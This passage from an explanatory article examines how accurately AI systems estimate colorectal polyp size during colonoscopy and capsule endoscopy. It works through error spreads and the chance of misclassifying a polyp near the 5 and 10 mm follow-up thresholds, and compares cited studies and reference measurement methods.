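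The limits pool all the test images, combining clear views with poor ones and small polyps with large ones, so they don't describe the uncertainty for an individual polyp. The model's average error was between 10% and 12% of the polyp's size in all three groups, so the error in millimetres must grow with size. For Gaussian errors, the average error is about 0.8σ. An average error of 11.5% then implies a σ of about 0.6 mm for a 4 mm polyp and 1.4 mm for a 9.5 mm polyp. The pooled figure of 0.83 mm is too large for the smaller polyp and too small for the larger one. Pernot's test of adaptivity is designed to detect this fault.

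The test conditions were also narrow. One endoscopist performed all the test colonoscopies with one type of endoscope, and the researchers selected images in which the snare was fully open and clearly visible. Size estimates could have much larger errors when polyps are blurred or partly hidden.

### A reading of 9.5 mm

Suppose the screen shows 9.5 mm, the error is Gaussian with σ = 0.83 mm, and all sizes were equally likely before the measurement. The polyp is at least 10 mm if the measurement is too low by at least 0.5 mm, or 0.6σ, which has a probability of 27%. The table also shows the probability for the larger σ estimated above.

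| Reading | Chance of at least 10 mm, σ = 0.83 mm | Chance of at least 10 mm, σ = 1.4 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 mm | 4% | 14% |
| 9.0 mm | 11% | 24% |
| 9.5 mm | 27% | 36% |
| 9.9 mm | 45% | 47% |
| 10.5 mm | 73% | 64% |

Large polyps are rarer than small ones, which lowers these probabilities. If polyps became half as common with every extra 2 mm, the 27% would fall to about 19%.

Displaying "7.9 to 11.1 mm" instead of "9.5 mm" would show that both follow-up plans are still possible. A simpler display could keep the single number and add a "near threshold" warning whenever the chance that the true size is on the other side of 10 mm exceeds 5%. With σ = 0.83 mm, the warning would appear for readings from 8.6 to 11.4 mm, and with σ = 1.4 mm, from 7.7 to 12.3 mm. A similar warning for the 5 mm limit would cover readings from about 3.8 to 6.2 mm. Many polyps are about that size, so doctors might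 come to ignore the warning.

A doctor who sees the warning can take another image, hold a snare beside the polyp or choose the earlier follow-up. An earlier follow-up has its own risks. ESGE estimates that a diagnostic colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about one patient in 2,000 and causes bleeding in one in 400. To weigh these risks against the risk of a late follow-up, the doctor needs the probability that the polyp is over the limit, not just a single size.

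### Estimates by eye

Most doctors estimate polyp size by eye, so a model with these errors could still improve on current practice. In *Polyp size measurement during colonoscopy using a virtual scale* (van Bokhorst, Houwen and colleagues, 2024), eight experts watched videos of 120 polyps and estimated each polyp's size by eye, by comparison with a snare, and with a virtual scale, which a laser in the endoscope adjusts for distance. The table gives the standard deviation of their estimates and two measures of how well they agreed about size groups.

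| Method | Standard deviation | Polyps that all eight put in the same group | Largest gap between experts in the share called 10 mm or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| By eye | 1.4 mm | 55% | 10.0 points |
| Beside a snare | 1.3 mm | 59% | 5.0 points |
| Virtual scale | 0.7 mm | 69% | 1.7 points |

A gap of 10 points means one expert put 12 more of the 120 polyps over the limit than another did. These figures measure disagreement between doctors, so they leave out any error all eight shared and are not directly comparable with the model's 0.83 mm.

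Artificial polyps have a known size, so errors in estimating it can be measured. Kaufman, Djinbachian and colleagues (2023), in *A Preclinical Blinded Randomized-Controlled Trial Evaluating the Clinical Relevance of Polyp Size*, analysed polyps within 20% of the 5 mm and 10 mm limits. Endoscopists judging by eye put 45% of those near 5 mm and 44% of those near 10 mm on the wrong side of the limit, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The virtual scale reduced these error rates to 28% and 26%.

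Most errors in visual estimates near 10 mm were underestimates, but a constant correction would not reliably fix them. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Polyp Size and Surveillance Colonoscopy* (Yousaf, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), 11 gastroenterologists watched videos of 11 artificial polyps, and overestimates caused most of the wrong follow-up plans. The doctors' estimates implied a follow-up that was too early in 27 cases and too late in seven. They were within 1 mm of the true size 36% of the time. An AI system that used a snare for scale was within 1 mm for nine of the 11 polyps and gave no wrong follow-up plans, but 11 polyps are too few to show that its plans would rarely be wrong.

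Doctors also tend to round polyp sizes to 5 and 10 mm, the two limits. Unrounded computer estimates avoid this problem, but rounding them to whole millimetres in the report would turn 9.5 into 10.

### Measuring in real time

*Development and validation of a real-time computer-aided measuring system* (Wang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) calculates a polyp's size from the pinhole relation, as distance × width in pixels / focal length. One network finds the polyp and another estimates its distance, in 28 milliseconds per frame. The software then corrects for the distortion of the wide-angle lens and for the polyp's thickness.

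The thickness correction resembles the one for the depth of a car's centre. If the near surface of a round polyp 8 mm wide is 10 mm from the lens, its widest part is 14 mm away. Using 10 mm in the formula would make the polyp seem 29% too small, so the software adds the polyp's radius to the distance. This doesn't suit a flat polyp, whose widest part is close to its near surface. If a flat polyp 8 mm wide is 25 mm away, adding 4 mm would make its estimated size 16% too large. This may be one reason Wang and colleagues found slightly larger errors for flat polyps.

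They first tested the system on 3,750 computer-generated images of 15 virtual polyps. The limits of agreement were −1.9 and 1.3 mm, which imply a σ of about 0.8 mm, similar to that of Yii's model, but with an average error of −0.3 mm. The system measured polyps of at least 10 mm as smaller than 10 mm in 12.9% of their images, and never measured a smaller polyp as above that threshold. Every error at the threshold would have delayed a patient's follow-up. The 12.9% is not a general error rate, because each polyp appeared in 250 images, so one or two polyps just over 10 mm could account for nearly all the errors.

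The second test used ten physical polyps in an artificial colon, measured twice, a week apart. In the first round, the system put 54 of 270 measurements (20%) in the wrong size group. Three of these were polyps of at least 5 mm measured as under 5 mm, and none were polyps under 10 mm measured as 10 mm or more. The other 51 must have been polyps under 5 mm measured as too large or polyps of at least 10 mm measured as too small. Polyps in those two size ranges accounted for 135 measurements, so 38% of those measurements were wrong. The same calculation gives 16% for the second round.

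Accuracy depended on the view. When the polyp was 15 to 35 mm away and in the centre of the image, the average error was about 4% and every polyp fell in the correct group. Across all views, the average error was about 9%. If the errors are Gaussian, a polyp measured at 9.5 mm has a 13% chance of being at least 10 mm when measured from the good view, and a 32% chance when measured from a typical one. Software could therefore look up a σ for each polyp's distance and position, and prompt the doctor to move the endoscope before measuring if σ is too large.

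Wang and colleagues plan to add a confidence measure that alerts the doctor when a polyp's size is near the 5 or 10 mm limit. They have not yet published results on real polyps.

### Confidence learned from stereo disagreement

Distance and position do not account for smoke, glare or a dirty lens. *Confidence-aware Monocular Depth Estimation for Minimally Invasive Surgery* (Asad, Colleoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-camera depth network trained to output a confidence for every pixel. Its images come from keyhole surgery, where some endoscopes have two lenses.

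To create the training targets, the researchers ran an ensemble of five stereo networks on each pair of images and measured how much their disparities varied. They converted the variance V at each pixel into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = exp(−V / (2s²))

Here s is a constant that the researchers chose (they call it σ, but it is not an uncertainty). They gave less weight to pixels with low confidence when training the network to estimate depth, and they added an output that learned to predict the confidence from a single image.

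Asad and colleagues call these confidences calibrated probabilities, but their values depend on s. For a pixel with V = 0.49, the confidence is 0.38 with s = 0.5, 0.61 with s = 0.7 and 0.78 with s = 1. They chose 0.7 after comparing how accurate the resulting depths were, so a confidence of 0.61 need not mean that a depth is right 61% of the time. GUPNet's score, exp(−σ), had the same weakness.

The tests also measured the accuracy of the depth estimates instead of the confidence estimates. On points that people had marked on surgical instruments in one surgical video, the average depth error fell from 2.04 to 1.79 mm, and the share of points within 2 mm rose from 72.4% to 77.9%. Weighting the pixels without adding the confidence output did slightly better on both measures, at 1.76 mm and 78.2%. The paper shows the predicted confidence only as pictures and does not test whether low confidence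 coincides with large errors.

Even an accurate prediction of this confidence would have limited value for measuring polyps, because the output is trained to predict where stereo networks disagree, not where the single-camera network is wrong. Smoke can cause both, but errors in overall scale affect mainly the single-camera network, because stereo networks can calculate scale from the known distance between the two lenses. If the single-camera network made a whole scene 20% too large, it would also make the polyp 20% too large, and the confidence could remain high.

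### Within 2 mm, four times out of five

Some patients swallow a capsule containing a camera instead of having a colonoscopy. Nobody can steer the capsule to a better view or place a snare beside a polyp. In the position statement *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, Triantafyllou, Tziatzios and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should estimate polyp size to within 2 mm in at least 80% of cases, and ideally in 90%. They intend these values as research targets rather than requirements for clinical use.

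If the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, a system that just meets the 80% target has an error standard deviation of 1.6 mm. A reading of 9.5 mm would then leave a 37% chance that the polyp is at least 10 mm. The target also does not limit the size of the remaining 20% of errors or the direction of any error. Software that underestimated every polyp by 1.9 mm would score 100% while reporting every polyp between 10 and 11.8 mm as smaller than 10 mm.

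The result also depends on which polyps are in the test. If 80% were between 2 and 6 mm, software that always estimated "4 mm" would pass. Yii's model was within 2 mm of the snare on at least 97% of its images, well above the ideal target, but it missed two of the eight images of polyps over the 10 mm limit. Testing polyps close to each limit, as Kaufman and colleagues did, would be more informative for these decisions.

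In their discussion, Triantafyllou and colleagues say that clinical use would benefit from confidence intervals and a size category alongside the estimate, but the statement the experts voted on includes neither. They also caution that the 10 mm limit may not carry over from colonoscopy to capsule endoscopy, because doctors inflate the colon for a colonoscopy but not for a capsule, and inflation can change a polyp's apparent size.

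### How large is the polyp really?

All these error figures depend on the reference measurement. If a snare labelled 10 mm opens to 9.5 mm, every reference size based on it will be about 5% too large. A model trained and tested with the same snares will learn the same error, and the average difference between its estimates and the reference sizes can still be zero. The bias of −0.03 mm in Yii's test therefore shows agreement with the snare, not with the polyp's true size. The snare can also squeeze a polyp out of shape, which Yii and colleagues suspect affected some of their measurements.

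Measuring the polyp after removal introduces other errors. ESGE recommends cutting out 1 to 2 mm of normal tissue around a small polyp, so the specimen from an 8 mm polyp can be 10 to 12 mm across. A pathologist who measured the whole specimen would record the polyp as over the limit. Large polyps often come out in pieces, which makes their original size hard to determine.

*Digital Microscopy in the Endoscopy Suite* (Aleksieva, Djinbachian and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring fresh specimens with a calibrated digital microscope. Three people independently measured 70 polyps, and their limits of agreement were within ±1 mm. If their errors were independent and equally large, each person's σ was at most about 0.36 mm. Removing random error of that size from a reference would reduce a 0.83 mm spread only to 0.75 mm.

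The three also agreed in every case on whether a polyp was over 5 mm, but the study did not test the 10 mm limit. People who measure the same specimen can agree and still share an error, such as one caused by a change in the polyp's shape during removal. The researchers consider their method the reference standard for developing AI systems, but the evidence so far shows that it is repeatable, not that it gives the polyp's size in the colon.

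A microscope also cannot measure every polyp. *Endoscopic Polyp Size Measurement Using a Laser-Based Sizing Probe*, a pilot study, compared a laser probe with microscope measurements and found an average difference of −0.10 mm. The probe was tried on 237 polyps and worked on 97. Only 41 polyps had both measurements, partly because some specimens did not come out in one piece. The small average difference therefore comes from polyps that were easy to measure.

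Doctors have to choose between a cold and a hot snare before they remove the polyp, but ESGE already advises them to finalise the follow-up plan after the pathologist's report arrives. A "near threshold" warning during the colonoscopy could prompt the doctor to photograph the polyp beside a snare and ask the pathologist to measure it without the surrounding normal tissue.
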